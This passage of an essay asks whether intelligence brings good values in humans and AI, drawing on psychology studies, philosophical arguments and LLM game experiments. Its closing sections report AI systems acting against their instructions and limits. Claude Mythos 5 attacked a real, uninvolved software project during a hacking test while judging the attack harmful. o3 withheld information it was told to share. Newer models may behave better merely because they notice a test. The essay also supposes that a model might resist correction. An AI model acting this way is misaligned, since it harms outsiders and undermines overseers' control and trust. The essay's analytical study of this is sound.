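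Simple arithmetic shows how this could produce Kahan's pattern. Suppose that everyone first notices the tempting wrong answer. People who expected a different answer check it with probability c, and people who expected that answer check it with the lower probability d. Anyone who checks finds the correct answer with probability a, which depends on ability, and anyone who doesn't check gets it wrong. The gap between the two groups is then

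ac − ad = a(c − d).

If c = 0.8 and d = 0.2, the gap is 24 percentage points for people with a = 0.4 and 45 points for people with a = 0.75. These numbers are invented, but they give almost the same gaps as the original experiment, even though nobody in the example cares which side wins.

One of Kahan and colleagues' own results fits this account. Even after the researchers allowed for politics, participants did about 26 points better when the correct answer was that the gun ban increased crime. The researchers had not predicted this, and they suggest that many people of all political views expected such a ban to fail. In the Covid experiment, people of both parties also did much better on one version of certain tables than on the version with the headings swapped.

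In three studies, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, tried to separate the influence of political identity from that of prior factual beliefs by measuring those beliefs beforehand and holding them constant. Political identity still affected how people reasoned, but it did not affect more able people more strongly. Prior factual beliefs fairly consistently had a stronger effect on more able people.

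Holding people's factual beliefs constant could hide motivated reasoning, because those beliefs may themselves be the product of years of it. In the later experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues, ability did not increase the effect of earlier beliefs either. People were about 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer matched what they already believed, at every level of numeracy. Kahan's result would be ambiguous even if it were reliable, because prior beliefs could explain it, but the evidence that able people actually reason this way is also shaky.

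The same three researchers compared people directly with an unbiased reasoner in *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020). In the first of the paper's two studies, 501 Americans rated how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true. One statement was that the average American worker's wages rose during Barack Obama's last four years in office. After each rating, participants saw the word "TRUE" or "FALSE", which they knew would be right two times in three. Later they rated all the statements again.

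Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer an unbiased person should reach. If p is the first rating and the signal is "TRUE", the new rating should be

(p × 2/3)/(p × 2/3 + (1 − p) × 1/3) = 2p/(1 + p).

A Democrat who starts at 80% should move to 89%, and a Republican who starts at 20% should move to 33%. They still disagree, although both have treated the evidence fairly. Political bias would mean moving too far after good news for one's own party, or not far enough after bad news.

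Across the two studies, people who scored higher on the reflection test ended up closer to the unbiased answer, and there was little evidence that they were more politically biased. This is some of the best evidence that ability helps people reason fairly about politics. But even a clever person can find few objections to a bare "TRUE" or "FALSE". The SS intellectuals worked in history, law and philosophy, where it is much easier to object to an unwelcome argument.

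### Bias that intelligence does not remove

Even if people of high ability are no more biased than others, they might still be very biased. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2018) pooled experiments on partisan bias and found an average effect of r = 0.245, which was almost the same among liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

*Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reviewed whether intelligence reduces myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own opinions. In one line of research, people wrote down arguments on both sides of a public issue. More intelligent people thought of more arguments in total, but intelligence was much less closely related to how many they gave against their own position. In another, participants criticised badly designed experiments. Those with better verbal ability wrote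 better criticisms, but they were harsher on experiments whose conclusions they disliked, to the same degree as other participants.

In their own experiment, Stanovich and West told some American students that a certain German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78% thought the United States should ban it. They told other students that the Ford Explorer was equally dangerous, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students above the median for intelligence showed the same bias as students below it.

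In further tests, the researchers found biased beliefs on 15 topics. Smokers, for example, were less likely than non-smokers to admit that second-hand smoke is harmful. The more able group was no less biased on any of the 15 topics.

Most of these participants were university students, who vary less in ability than the general population. This can weaken correlations, but it is very unlikely to have hidden a strong relation, because several of the correlations were close to zero. The result also fits the finding that people of high and low cognitive ability are both prejudiced, but towards different groups.

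Intelligence does help when people know they have to set their opinions aside. In one kind of logic problem, participants have to accept that everything people smoke is good for their health, then decide whether it follows that cigarettes are too. It does, though the conclusion is absurd. The instructions tell participants to ignore what they know about the world, and more intelligent people are better at doing so. Stanovich and colleagues argue that people rarely get such an instruction outside a courtroom, and that without one, intelligent people are often no quicker than others to notice that they should be fair.

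### Does ability increase, reduce or not affect the bias?

The evidence that ability increases the bias is weak, because it depends heavily on Kahan's two experiments and on surveys whose results have several other explanations. The effect could still be real for some topics. Stagnaro and colleagues' results came closest to the original pattern on taxation, though the difference was not statistically significant. The effect could also be real for complicated arguments, where ingenuity helps more, but researchers have tested these less thoroughly than tables of numbers.

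The evidence that able people are more accurate is stronger than the evidence that they are less biased. Suppose a less numerate person reads a table correctly 45% of the time when its result favours their side and 36% of the time when it doesn't, while a more numerate person manages 65% and 56%. The more numerate person makes fewer mistakes, but both favour their own side by 9 points. Stagnaro and colleagues' results look much like this. There is moderate evidence that able people are less biased when they are told to ignore their opinions, or when the task leaves little room for argument, as with Tappin's true-or-false signals, but the evidence is thin in other settings.

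In ordinary political reasoning, ability probably leaves bias towards one's own side roughly unchanged. The evidence for this is fairly strong for numeracy and partisan data, because Stagnaro and colleagues had a large representative sample and found almost no difference. It is weaker for general intelligence, because Stanovich and colleagues studied mainly students, and there is almost none for people outside rich Western countries.

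All these experiments concern beliefs about facts, and people's values depend only partly on such beliefs. A conservative who reads the table correctly and learns that a gun ban reduced crime may still oppose the ban because they think people have a right to carry a gun. Better reasoning would have corrected a factual mistake without changing what that person wants.

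## Arguments from human evidence to the values of AI

If better reasoning can correct people's factual beliefs without changing what they want, the same might be true of a machine. Some writers nevertheless argue from human experience that a very intelligent machine would probably have decent goals. The orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible, so these writers can accept it and still be right about which minds are likely.

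A commenter on an online essay, *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, says that it may be possible in principle to build a machine with any combination of intelligence and goals, but that some combinations are much easier to build than others. In these terms, the optimists claim that the combinations that are easy to build mostly have good goals.

### Extending the human trend

The simplest argument from humans to machines is an extrapolation:

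1. More intelligent people behave better on average.
2. The trend continues beyond the human range and applies to machines.
3. A superintelligent machine would therefore probably behave very well.

Suppose a machine had an IQ of 250, ten standard deviations above the human average. Suppose also that intelligence correlates 0.2 with moral conduct, roughly the figure for avoiding crime or giving to charity, and that the relation stays linear even at that IQ. The machine's expected moral score would be 0.2 × 10 = 2 standard deviations above the human average, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.2²) = 0.98, so it would have a 2% chance of being less moral than the average person.

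The answer depends heavily on the measure of morality. Agreeableness is closer to a final goal than a clean criminal record is, and Stanek and Ones found a correlation of −0.01 between it and general ability. With that figure, the machine would have a 54% chance of falling below the human average. The straight-line relation is an even bigger assumption, because researchers have little data on people more than three standard deviations above average, and in Finland the decline in offending had already levelled off among the highest scorers.

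In an online exchange about whether orthogonality holds for humans, one participant compared extrapolating from humans to AI with extrapolating in rocketry. Large rockets such as the Saturn V tend to blow up less often than small ones from new companies, but nobody would conclude that a rocket a hundred times larger than the Saturn V is safe to launch untested.

Another participant objected that the rocket trend has an explanation that does not apply to brains. Engineers test large rockets more thoroughly because their explosions cost more, but nobody tests clever brains more thoroughly than others. If intelligence and goals are independent in AI, there should be some reason why they seem related in humans.

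That is a fair demand, but meeting it may not help the optimist. If large rockets are safe because they are tested, the trend would not hold for a large rocket that nobody had tested. Similarly, the human correlation is evidence about AI only if whatever produces it in people is also present in the AI. Several of the likely causes, such as self-control and better lawful prospects, could produce the correlation even if intelligent people didn't have better final goals.

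### Education and better goals

Aaronson relies on history instead of a trend line. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Education and knowledge have improved people's goals, as well as their ability to achieve them.
2. If intelligence and goals were independent in practice, learning would improve only the ability.
3. They are therefore not independent in practice, and a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible but not what we should expect by default.

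Aaronson calls his position the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", since "orthogonal" means "at right angles". Correlations can also be expressed as angles. If each measure is treated as a vector whose coordinates are each person's difference from the average, the correlation between two measures is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A correlation of 0.2 gives an angle of 78 degrees, and −0.01 gives 91 degrees. So the records of crime and charitable giving fit Aaronson's description quite well, but agreeableness is almost exactly at right angles to intelligence.

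His evidence that education improves goals includes the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He concedes that the world would be better if A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons, had never learned how. He also accepts that someone with an IQ of 180 who has mastered philosophy and science may care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that much.

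This history is evidence about knowledge more than intelligence. The people who abolished slavery were presumably born with much the same brains as their great-grandparents who had tolerated it, so values can change a great deal while natural ability stays the same. But an advanced AI would also have plenty of knowledge, so Aaronson could restate his argument in terms of knowledge.

A more serious problem is that learning can improve what people do without improving their final goals. Another commenter on *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* gives the example of a child who steals without knowing that it makes the victim suffer. The child stops after finding out, because the child already cared about other people's suffering. A psychopath who learned the same fact would carry on. Most people have some moral goals that knowledge can help them achieve, so education could improve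 human conduct even if intelligence had no influence on final goals.

Some moral change probably alters people's basic values, as when they come to care about a group whose suffering they once knew about and ignored. But education can also pass on bad values, as the early support for the Nazis among German students suggests.

Aaronson argues that anyone who accepts orthogonality in practice must prefer that everyone who does not share their values remain ignorant. People do prefer this in some cases, which is why governments keep weapon designs secret. Educating humans is likely to turn out well because most students already have fairly ordinary goals. Someone can therefore favour schools and still worry about teaching everything to a machine whose goals are unknown.

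He also describes the Second World War as a huge test of the thesis, and says the more moral side won partly because it attracted more thoughtful people. The war is a poor test, because the Nazis had driven many of those people out, and the winning side included Stalin's Soviet Union, whose army did most of the fighting against Germany on land.

Separately, Aaronson doubts that powerful AIs will pursue one goal single-mindedly, since it is already unclear whether ChatGPT's goal is to be helpful, to predict the next piece of text, both or neither. He thinks an AI whose goals included the pursuit of wisdom would not turn people into paperclips. That may be right, but the safety would then come from that goal, and developers would still have to make sure the AI had it.

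Aaronson has since become less confident. In his 2025 post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about the book of that name by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he writes that he doesn't know whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities "in the sense that will matter in practice". He now wants governments to be more cautious about AI. He mentions in *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now* that he and Soares discussed the orthogonality thesis at a conference in Berkeley that year, but doesn't say what either of them argued.

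### Moral learning as a part of general learning

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, offers something Aaronson's argument lacks, a mechanism that could connect intelligence with morality:

1. To learn about the world, a child has to work out what other people want and believe, and has to trust and cooperate with them.
2. These same abilities make the child responsive to harm, unfairness and other people's needs.
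3. A machine with general intelligence might therefore acquire moral sensitivity in a similar way, and removing it might damage the machine's intelligence.

Much of his evidence comes from research on children. By nine months, infants can tell what someone is trying to do. In their second year, they spontaneously help a stranger who has failed at a task, without being promised a reward. At three or four, they resist an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. Brain imaging is consistent with these findings, because moral judgement seems to use the same network of regions as memory, imagining the future and working out what others are thinking.

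Railton thinks that all learning requires trust. An infant who refused to rely on her senses until she had proof that they worked could never get that proof, since it would have to come through her senses. Similarly, she has to begin by trusting the people around her, and can then learn from experience whom to trust less.

Railton accepts that Machiavellian people can be intelligent and successful, which seems to count against a link between intelligence and moral values. But he points out that they exploit knowledge that more cooperative people built up. A society made up entirely of manipulators would be bad at finding things out. Self-driving cars, for example, would learn to drive safely much faster if they shared their data than if each kept its own to gain an advantage over the others.

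That is a good reason to think that a group needs cooperation to become intelligent, but a weaker reason to think that every intelligent member must care about the others, because a selfish member can learn from what the rest have discovered.

It is also a large step from understanding other people to caring about them. Railton says that an artificial system could respond to people's concerns without having feelings, as long as it gave their goals "intrinsic weight" when comparing possible actions. A simple way to write this is

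value of an action = benefit to own goals + w × benefit to others' goals,

where w is the weight. Learning more about people gives the system a better estimate of how an action would benefit them, but it does not determine w. A kind person and a swindler may both predict perfectly well what a pensioner wants, and the swindler's w is zero. For a sadist it is negative.

Railton suggests that AIs could at least negotiate terms of cooperation with us, as governments and companies do, and keep to them because everyone gains. This could work even if the AIs cared about no one, but only if they needed us. With the payoffs in the Warwick experiments, cooperation could sustain itself if the chance of another round was at least (50 − 48)/(50 − 25), or 8%. If a machine would still get 47 points a round, instead of 25, after cooperation broke down, the required chance would rise to (50 − 48)/(50 − 47),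 or 67%. If the machine could get more than 48 without us, no chance of another round would be high enough.

Dung's main reply to Railton is that a superintelligence could understand morality without wanting to follow it. He adds that such a machine would have a reason to keep its goals. A machine that wants only paperclips can predict that it would make fewer of them if it came to want something else. That would be a bad outcome by its present standards, however good the machine was at moral philosophy.

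People seem to rethink their final goals, so Dung has to explain why a machine would be different. He suggests that people's truly final goals may be basic drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons themselves out of. This is not very convincing, since hunger strikers have starved to death for a cause.

His other, better suggestion is that intelligence and goals could be independent in AI even if they are connected in humans, because AI systems and humans acquire their goals differently. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which developers choose a rule that scores the system's behaviour (a reward function) and the system learns to get high scores. Developers can choose almost any rule, including a pointless one. Some systems trained on video games have become very good at going round in circles forever because this earned them rewards.

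Dung oversimplifies by treating the reward function as the system's final goal, since a system may learn to pursue something that merely correlated with high scores during training. This doesn't help Railton much, because the learned goal need not be moral. In Railton's favour, a video game is a narrow task, and Dung leaves open whether developers could teach a superintelligence its full range of abilities with just any reward function. If those abilities could only come from long cooperation with people, for example, good values might be harder to leave out.

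### Knowing moral truths and acting on them

Some philosophers think that reason alone could close the gap between understanding and wanting. Dung discusses a version of this argument from Olle Häggström:

1. There are objective moral truths, and it is possible to know them.
2. A superintelligence would therefore know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.
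4. A superintelligence would therefore be motivated to act morally.

Many specialists favour these views. In a 2020 survey, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that moral judgements motivate.

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* supports a similar argument with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. The essay argues that a fully rational person would see that the preference makes no sense and drop it, and that a superintelligence would likewise see that paperclips are not worth pursuing.

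The obvious objection is that intelligent psychopaths exist. The essay replies that even psychopaths care about their own suffering, and that humans often fail to do what they have most reason to do, while a fully rational machine would always do it. But if human irrationality is a reason to discount clever people who are wicked, it is also a reason to discount those who are kind, so the reply makes human evidence almost irrelevant to the argument.

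The essay also expresses less confidence than its argument might suggest, giving moral realism an 85% chance of being true and the orthogonality thesis about 50%. Since the argument works only if realism is true, these figures imply that even if objective moral truths exist, a superintelligence would have about a 59% chance (0.50/0.85) of being moral.

Dung replies to Häggström that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and feel no inclination to act on any of them. A strict internalist would say that this professor does not sincerely judge anything to be wrong, but the professor would behave just as badly either way. Internalists could say the same of a superintelligence that said killing was wrong and then killed everyone.

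### Why people expect clever machines to be good

The idea that intelligence brings goodness seems to appeal to people who have never read these arguments. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered studies with about 3,900 people in the United Kingdom. Participants typically read a short description of an invented AI called OmegaAI or, in some studies, a man called Tom. Some studies compared people who read about a more intelligent agent with people who read about a less intelligent one. Others asked the same people about the agent before and after a breakthrough made it far more intelligent.

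The table gives effect sizes for AI from four of the studies. Each is the difference that higher intelligence made to the ratings, divided by a standard deviation.

| Study | What participants read | Morality | Trust | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Experts expect AI to surpass humans, or never to match them | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Pilot B | OmegaAI succeeds or fails at designing a vaccine | 0.63 | 1.13 | −0.22 |
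| Study 2b | A breakthrough makes OmegaAI much better at achieving its goals | 1.07* | 1.05 | −0.17 |
| Study 3 | The same, but participants rate the change directly | 0.92* | 0.78 | 0.46 |

\* Moral motivation only.

The last two rows use the standard deviation of each person's change, so they are not directly comparable with the first two. In Pilot A, the average morality rating rose from 2.57 to 3.20 on a seven-point scale, but people still expected AI to be less moral than the average human. Pilot B is obviously flawed because designing a vaccine is both good and clever. When Myers and Everett described only a general gain in intelligence in Pilot C, the effect on morality ratings was only 0.22.

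The later studies are more relevant to the orthogonality thesis because they told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. They also asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing moral norms, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. In Study 2a, the level of intelligence accounted for about 50% of the otherwise unexplained variation in ratings of competence and 16% of that in ratings of motivation. People mainly expected the more intelligent agent to understand morality better, which is reasonable, but they also expected it to care more about morality.

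In Study 2b, participants drew this conclusion more strongly about OmegaAI than about Tom, for whom the effect on moral motivation was 0.56. The difference disappeared in Study 3, where participants rated the change directly. Even the inference about Tom looks doubtful, because intelligent people score no higher than others on agreeableness.

People may hold the belief less firmly than these results suggest. Participants knew almost nothing about OmegaAI except how intelligent it was, so they had little else to base a rating on. In Study 3, they also expected the breakthrough to make OmegaAI more dangerous as well as more trustworthy.

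The public's inference is partly right for current AI. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable models tend to agree more closely with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this mostly to developers' safety training. The trend among AI models would then have the same kind of explanation as the trend among rockets. People who think intelligence itself makes models moral may see less reason to pay for safety training, and a developer could release a highly capable model without it.

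## Which causes of the human pattern could carry over to AI

The human link between intelligence and good conduct probably has several causes. Each depends on a feature of human life, such as having partners who remember how they were treated, or a career to lose. Whether the link would hold in an AI depends on how many of these features the AI shares.

### What the correlation leaves out

People with IQs of 160 are four standard deviations above average in ability. If ability correlates 0.2 with some measure of morality and the relation is a straight line, their average moral score is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 standard deviations above the population mean. Individual scores again vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.98, so the population mean is 0.8/0.98 = 0.82 of the group's standard deviations below the group's average. If the scores follow a bell curve, 21% of the group, or about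 one in five, would be less moral than the average person on that measure.

Even this is partly guesswork, since only about one person in 31,600 scores so high. The Swedish study of violent crime should have included only about 22 such men, and its scale did not separate them from men with an IQ of 130. The data don't cover minds beyond the human range or minds that developed in some other way.

Extending the line to machines also assumes that their scores would have the same spread as people's, 0.98. People have similar brains and mostly similar upbringings, and machines could differ from each other much more. If the expected score stayed at 0.8 but the spread were 3, the chance of a score below the human mean would rise from 21% to 39%, and the chance of a score more than two human standard deviations below it would rise from 0.2% to 18%. The second increase matters more because the worry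 about AI is mainly about very bad goals, not slightly worse ones.

### Gains from repeated dealings

The abler students at Warwick cooperated more because they were better at keeping a profitable arrangement going. This cause applies only when partners meet again, remember what happened and can retaliate. A chatbot often starts a conversation with little or no record of earlier ones, and a user it treated badly can do little to retaliate. But developers can give an AI agent a memory and a lasting identity, and a company whose agent negotiates with the same suppliers every month would have good reason to want both.

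Researchers have tested how AI systems behave in such dealings by having language models (systems like ChatGPT, which learn to produce text) play the same games as human volunteers. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models showed similar skill in games of coordination and strategic thinking, but their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play the game once.

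The company that made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation. From older to newer models, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% at OpenAI and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% at Google. OpenAI's fall is partly due to the very small size of GPT-5 Nano, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Still, the results don't suggest that models automatically become more cooperative as their strategic skill improves.

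The last round of a ten-round game is the most informative because nobody can punish a defection in it. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, then never in the tenth. A player who cooperates only for its own gain would do the same. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be something like a final goal for the Claude models, but accepts that they may just not tend to reason backwards from the end of the game. Their training data probably also includes a lot of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, some of it praising cooperation.

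Memory alone does not reliably produce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, played a trust game without writing out any reasoning. It cooperated 10% of the time when it could see no earlier rounds, 54% when it could see one, and 7% when it could see forty. Another Meta model almost always cooperated in a public goods game, no matter how many earlier rounds it could see. Neither model seems to have used the record of earlier rounds to protect its future gains.

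More recent models that reason before they answer seem to use the record better. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. The partner's strategy accounted for about 84% of the variation in cooperation that the experiment's other factors did not explain. When the researchers changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always most profitable, the models cooperated every time. This cause can therefore carry over to AI, but like the bargains Railton proposed, it works only while the AI depends on people.

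### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Some researchers have reported that reasoning makes language models less cooperative, which would be the opposite of the human pattern. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared ordinary models with "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials of two single-round games.

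| Developer | Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma, without and with reasoning | Public goods game, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o and o1 | 95 and 16 | 96 and 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96 and 3 | 100 and 2 |
| DeepSeek | V3 and R1 | 3 and 0 | 23 and 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 100 and 96 | 99 and 93 |

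GPT-4o and o1 had different training, so reasoning may not explain the difference between them. The Claude comparison is cleaner because it uses the same model with extended thinking off and on, and the difference is small. Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps, and its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33% when it used 15 steps. However, GPT-4o also wrote the steps, and in one example the last was to "ensure self-interest", which largely determines the answer.

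When the public goods game lasted ten rounds, groups of four o1 models cooperated about 20% of the time and earned an average of 740 points, while groups of four GPT-4o models earned 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its generous GPT-4o partners by free riding on them. But o1 was bad at building cooperation that benefited everyone, which the more intelligent Warwick students did well.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeated a human experiment with language models. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute to a shared pool, and chose whether to join a group whose members could punish and reward each other. Each player earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if no one contributed. People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Llama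 3.3, which does not reason at length, contributed 18.7, and the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

In the same data, however, OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more when it was set to reason more. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Its earnings fell from 43.7 tokens a round to 37.0, less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Punishment probably explains much of the drop, since the punisher gives up one token to take three from the victim. The models tested are all old now, and the experiments together don't support a general rule that reasoning makes AI models selfish.

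All the games above reward selfishness in some way. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested cooperation without that incentive. Ten copies of a model each held information that the others needed, and sending it cost nothing. The instructions told every copy to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the less capable o3-mini achieved 50%.

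To find out whether o3 was unable or unwilling, the researchers automated half of each exchange. When the software answered every request for information, the o3 copies reached 95% of the best result, so they could do the work. When the software made the requests and the copies only had to answer them, the copies reached 15%. They were evidently withholding information, although they gained nothing by it.

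Across the eight models Yadav and colleagues tested, general ability correlated 0.16 with performance. With so few models, the margin of error runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be strong in either direction. It is also puzzling that o3-mini did much worse (17%) when the software made the requests than when the copies made their own. Willingness to help may depend on small details of the task. But o3 clearly had the ability to help, instructions to help and no reason to refuse, and it still mostly did not help.

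### Self-control, prospects and fear of punishment

Self-control probably explains part of the link between intelligence and crime in people, especially violent crime. People need it to resist impulses they would later regret, such as getting drunk or starting a fight, which language models don't do. But a language model can lose track of an instruction during a long task. More capable models may do so less often, which would prevent some accidental harm.

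Self-control serves whatever goals an agent has. Most people's long-term aims are fairly decent, so someone who resists impulses usually behaves better. The same ability would make an AI with a harmful goal more dangerous, because it could behave well until acting on that goal was likely to succeed.

Better lawful prospects deter crime only if a crime would put future income at risk. In the earlier example of the two teenagers, the abler boy refrained from a crime worth 10 mainly because he would lose future earnings. An AI has no career to lose, so the only deterrent left is the expected fine of 2, which is less than the gain from the crime.

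Developers could create something similar to lawful prospects by rewarding an agent for good conduct. Yadav and colleagues found that a 10% bonus for sharing information made models that had withheld it cooperate more. But the reward would have to stay more attractive than the alternatives, and a more capable agent would have better alternatives.

Fear of punishment works only on an agent that expects the penalty and minds suffering it. Developers do penalise models during training, but unlike a prison sentence, this penalty changes the system itself, making it less likely to repeat the behaviour whether or not it remembers anything to fear. After release, a developer can withdraw or retrain a model, but that threat would deter only a model that wanted to avoid it, and such a model might resist correction in other ways. Deterrence also fails when the agent expects to escape detection, just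 as Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating when nobody could retaliate.

### Norms from human writing and human approval

AI shares social learning with humans more fully than any of these other causes. People learn moral rules from those around them, and a language model learns from more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime, much of it about promises, fairness and blame. Developers then train it to give answers that people approve of. Because such a system starts from a record of human thought, it may be less alien than Bostrom's picture of a vast space of possible minds suggests.

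The Minnesota survey suggests that bright students absorb the values of their college faster than others do. More capable models might likewise absorb the values in their training more fully, and this is the best reason to expect the human pattern to carry over. Some of Affonso's results fit this idea, with Anthropic's cheaper models cooperating about 40% of the time and its more capable ones about 70%.

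It also weakens Dung's argument from reinforcement learning, which he accepts may not apply to systems trained in other ways. Language models go through reinforcement learning, but they first learn much of what they know by imitating people, and they may pick up some human attitudes in the process.

Human writing, however, contains every kind of value. A model learns to continue both sermons and fraudsters' emails, and to do this well it needs to understand both kinds of writer. That understanding gives it moral judgement at most, and which attitudes it acts on depends heavily on later training. According to Myers and Everett, a highly capable model that never had safety training, or was retrained to remove its effects, does not match human moral views in the same way. The large differences between developers' models in Affonso's games also suggest that later training matters a lot, since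 the companies all start from broadly similar text.

Evaluators can only judge what they see, so a model trained towards their approval can earn it without adopting their values. Human education has the same weakness, since students can earn marks without adopting their teachers' values.

### Social emotions

Most people feel some sympathy for others, and some guilt when they hurt them, whatever their IQ. These emotions probably depend on a long childhood spent relying on other people, and on the kind of emotional learning that seems to be weak in psychopaths. A language model has had no such childhood. It can describe guilt very well, but that is poor evidence that anything like guilt affects its choices.

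The human data would not reveal how much this matters, because nearly everyone in them has these emotions. Suppose that

moral score = a + b × ability,

with both measured in human standard deviations. The studies estimate b, the effect of differences in ability. Emotions that almost everyone shares mostly affect a, the starting point, which is zero for people by definition. If a machine without them started two standard deviations lower, and b were 0.2, it would need an ability ten standard deviations above the human average just to reach the moral score of an ordinary person. That corresponds to an IQ of 250.

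*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* found that emotion had no detectable overall effect on whether the reasoning models cooperated. This doesn't support the idea that a model able to reason about a partner will also have social emotions. It also doesn't show that the models are callous, since a player can ignore emotional signals and still be generous.

An AI might not need the emotions themselves. Railton suggested giving other people's goals a weight of their own in the system's decisions, and developers could try to train a model to do this. They would then need to check that the model still gave those goals weight when it was working on another task.

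### A model that attacked what it called harmful

An incident in July 2026 shows how that can fail. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model was supposed to attack a simulated network, but it tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the test's limits in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. It had internet access and ran without the safeguards Anthropic applies to its public models. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

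The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so it might simply have made a factual mistake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation. They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They let the model continue the task in some runs and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise in others.

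With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet when left to continue the task, it attacked just as often as before, and it still attacked in every run with all 16 additions. An explicit instruction not to attack prevented most attacks, but the model still attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on how the question was worded. It was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

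This is close to Dung's distinction between moral understanding and moral motivation, in a system that people actually use. Mythos 5 could make the right judgement, but that judgement did not control what it did. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. In the rest, the question of harm may never have come up, so it would be too simple to say that the model knew it was harming someone and didn't care. A person absorbed in a difficult task can also overlook something they would recognise at once if a colleague asked.

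However, Mythos 5's mistakes favored continuing its task. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument about whether the maintainer was real, and all the clearly bad arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which meant the model could continue. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these mistakes, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task. They suggest that training the model to behave well may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, though they didn't know enough about Anthropic's training to confirm this.

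They also ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model than Mythos 5, in 8%. When Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did not carry out an attack, the main stated reason was a practical obstacle. Greater ability could easily lead models like these to do more harm, because it removes such obstacles.

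Two later Anthropic models attempted the final stage far less often, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none, so a model from the same company can be highly capable without behaving like Mythos 5. But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their conduct, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better values rather than noticing the test.
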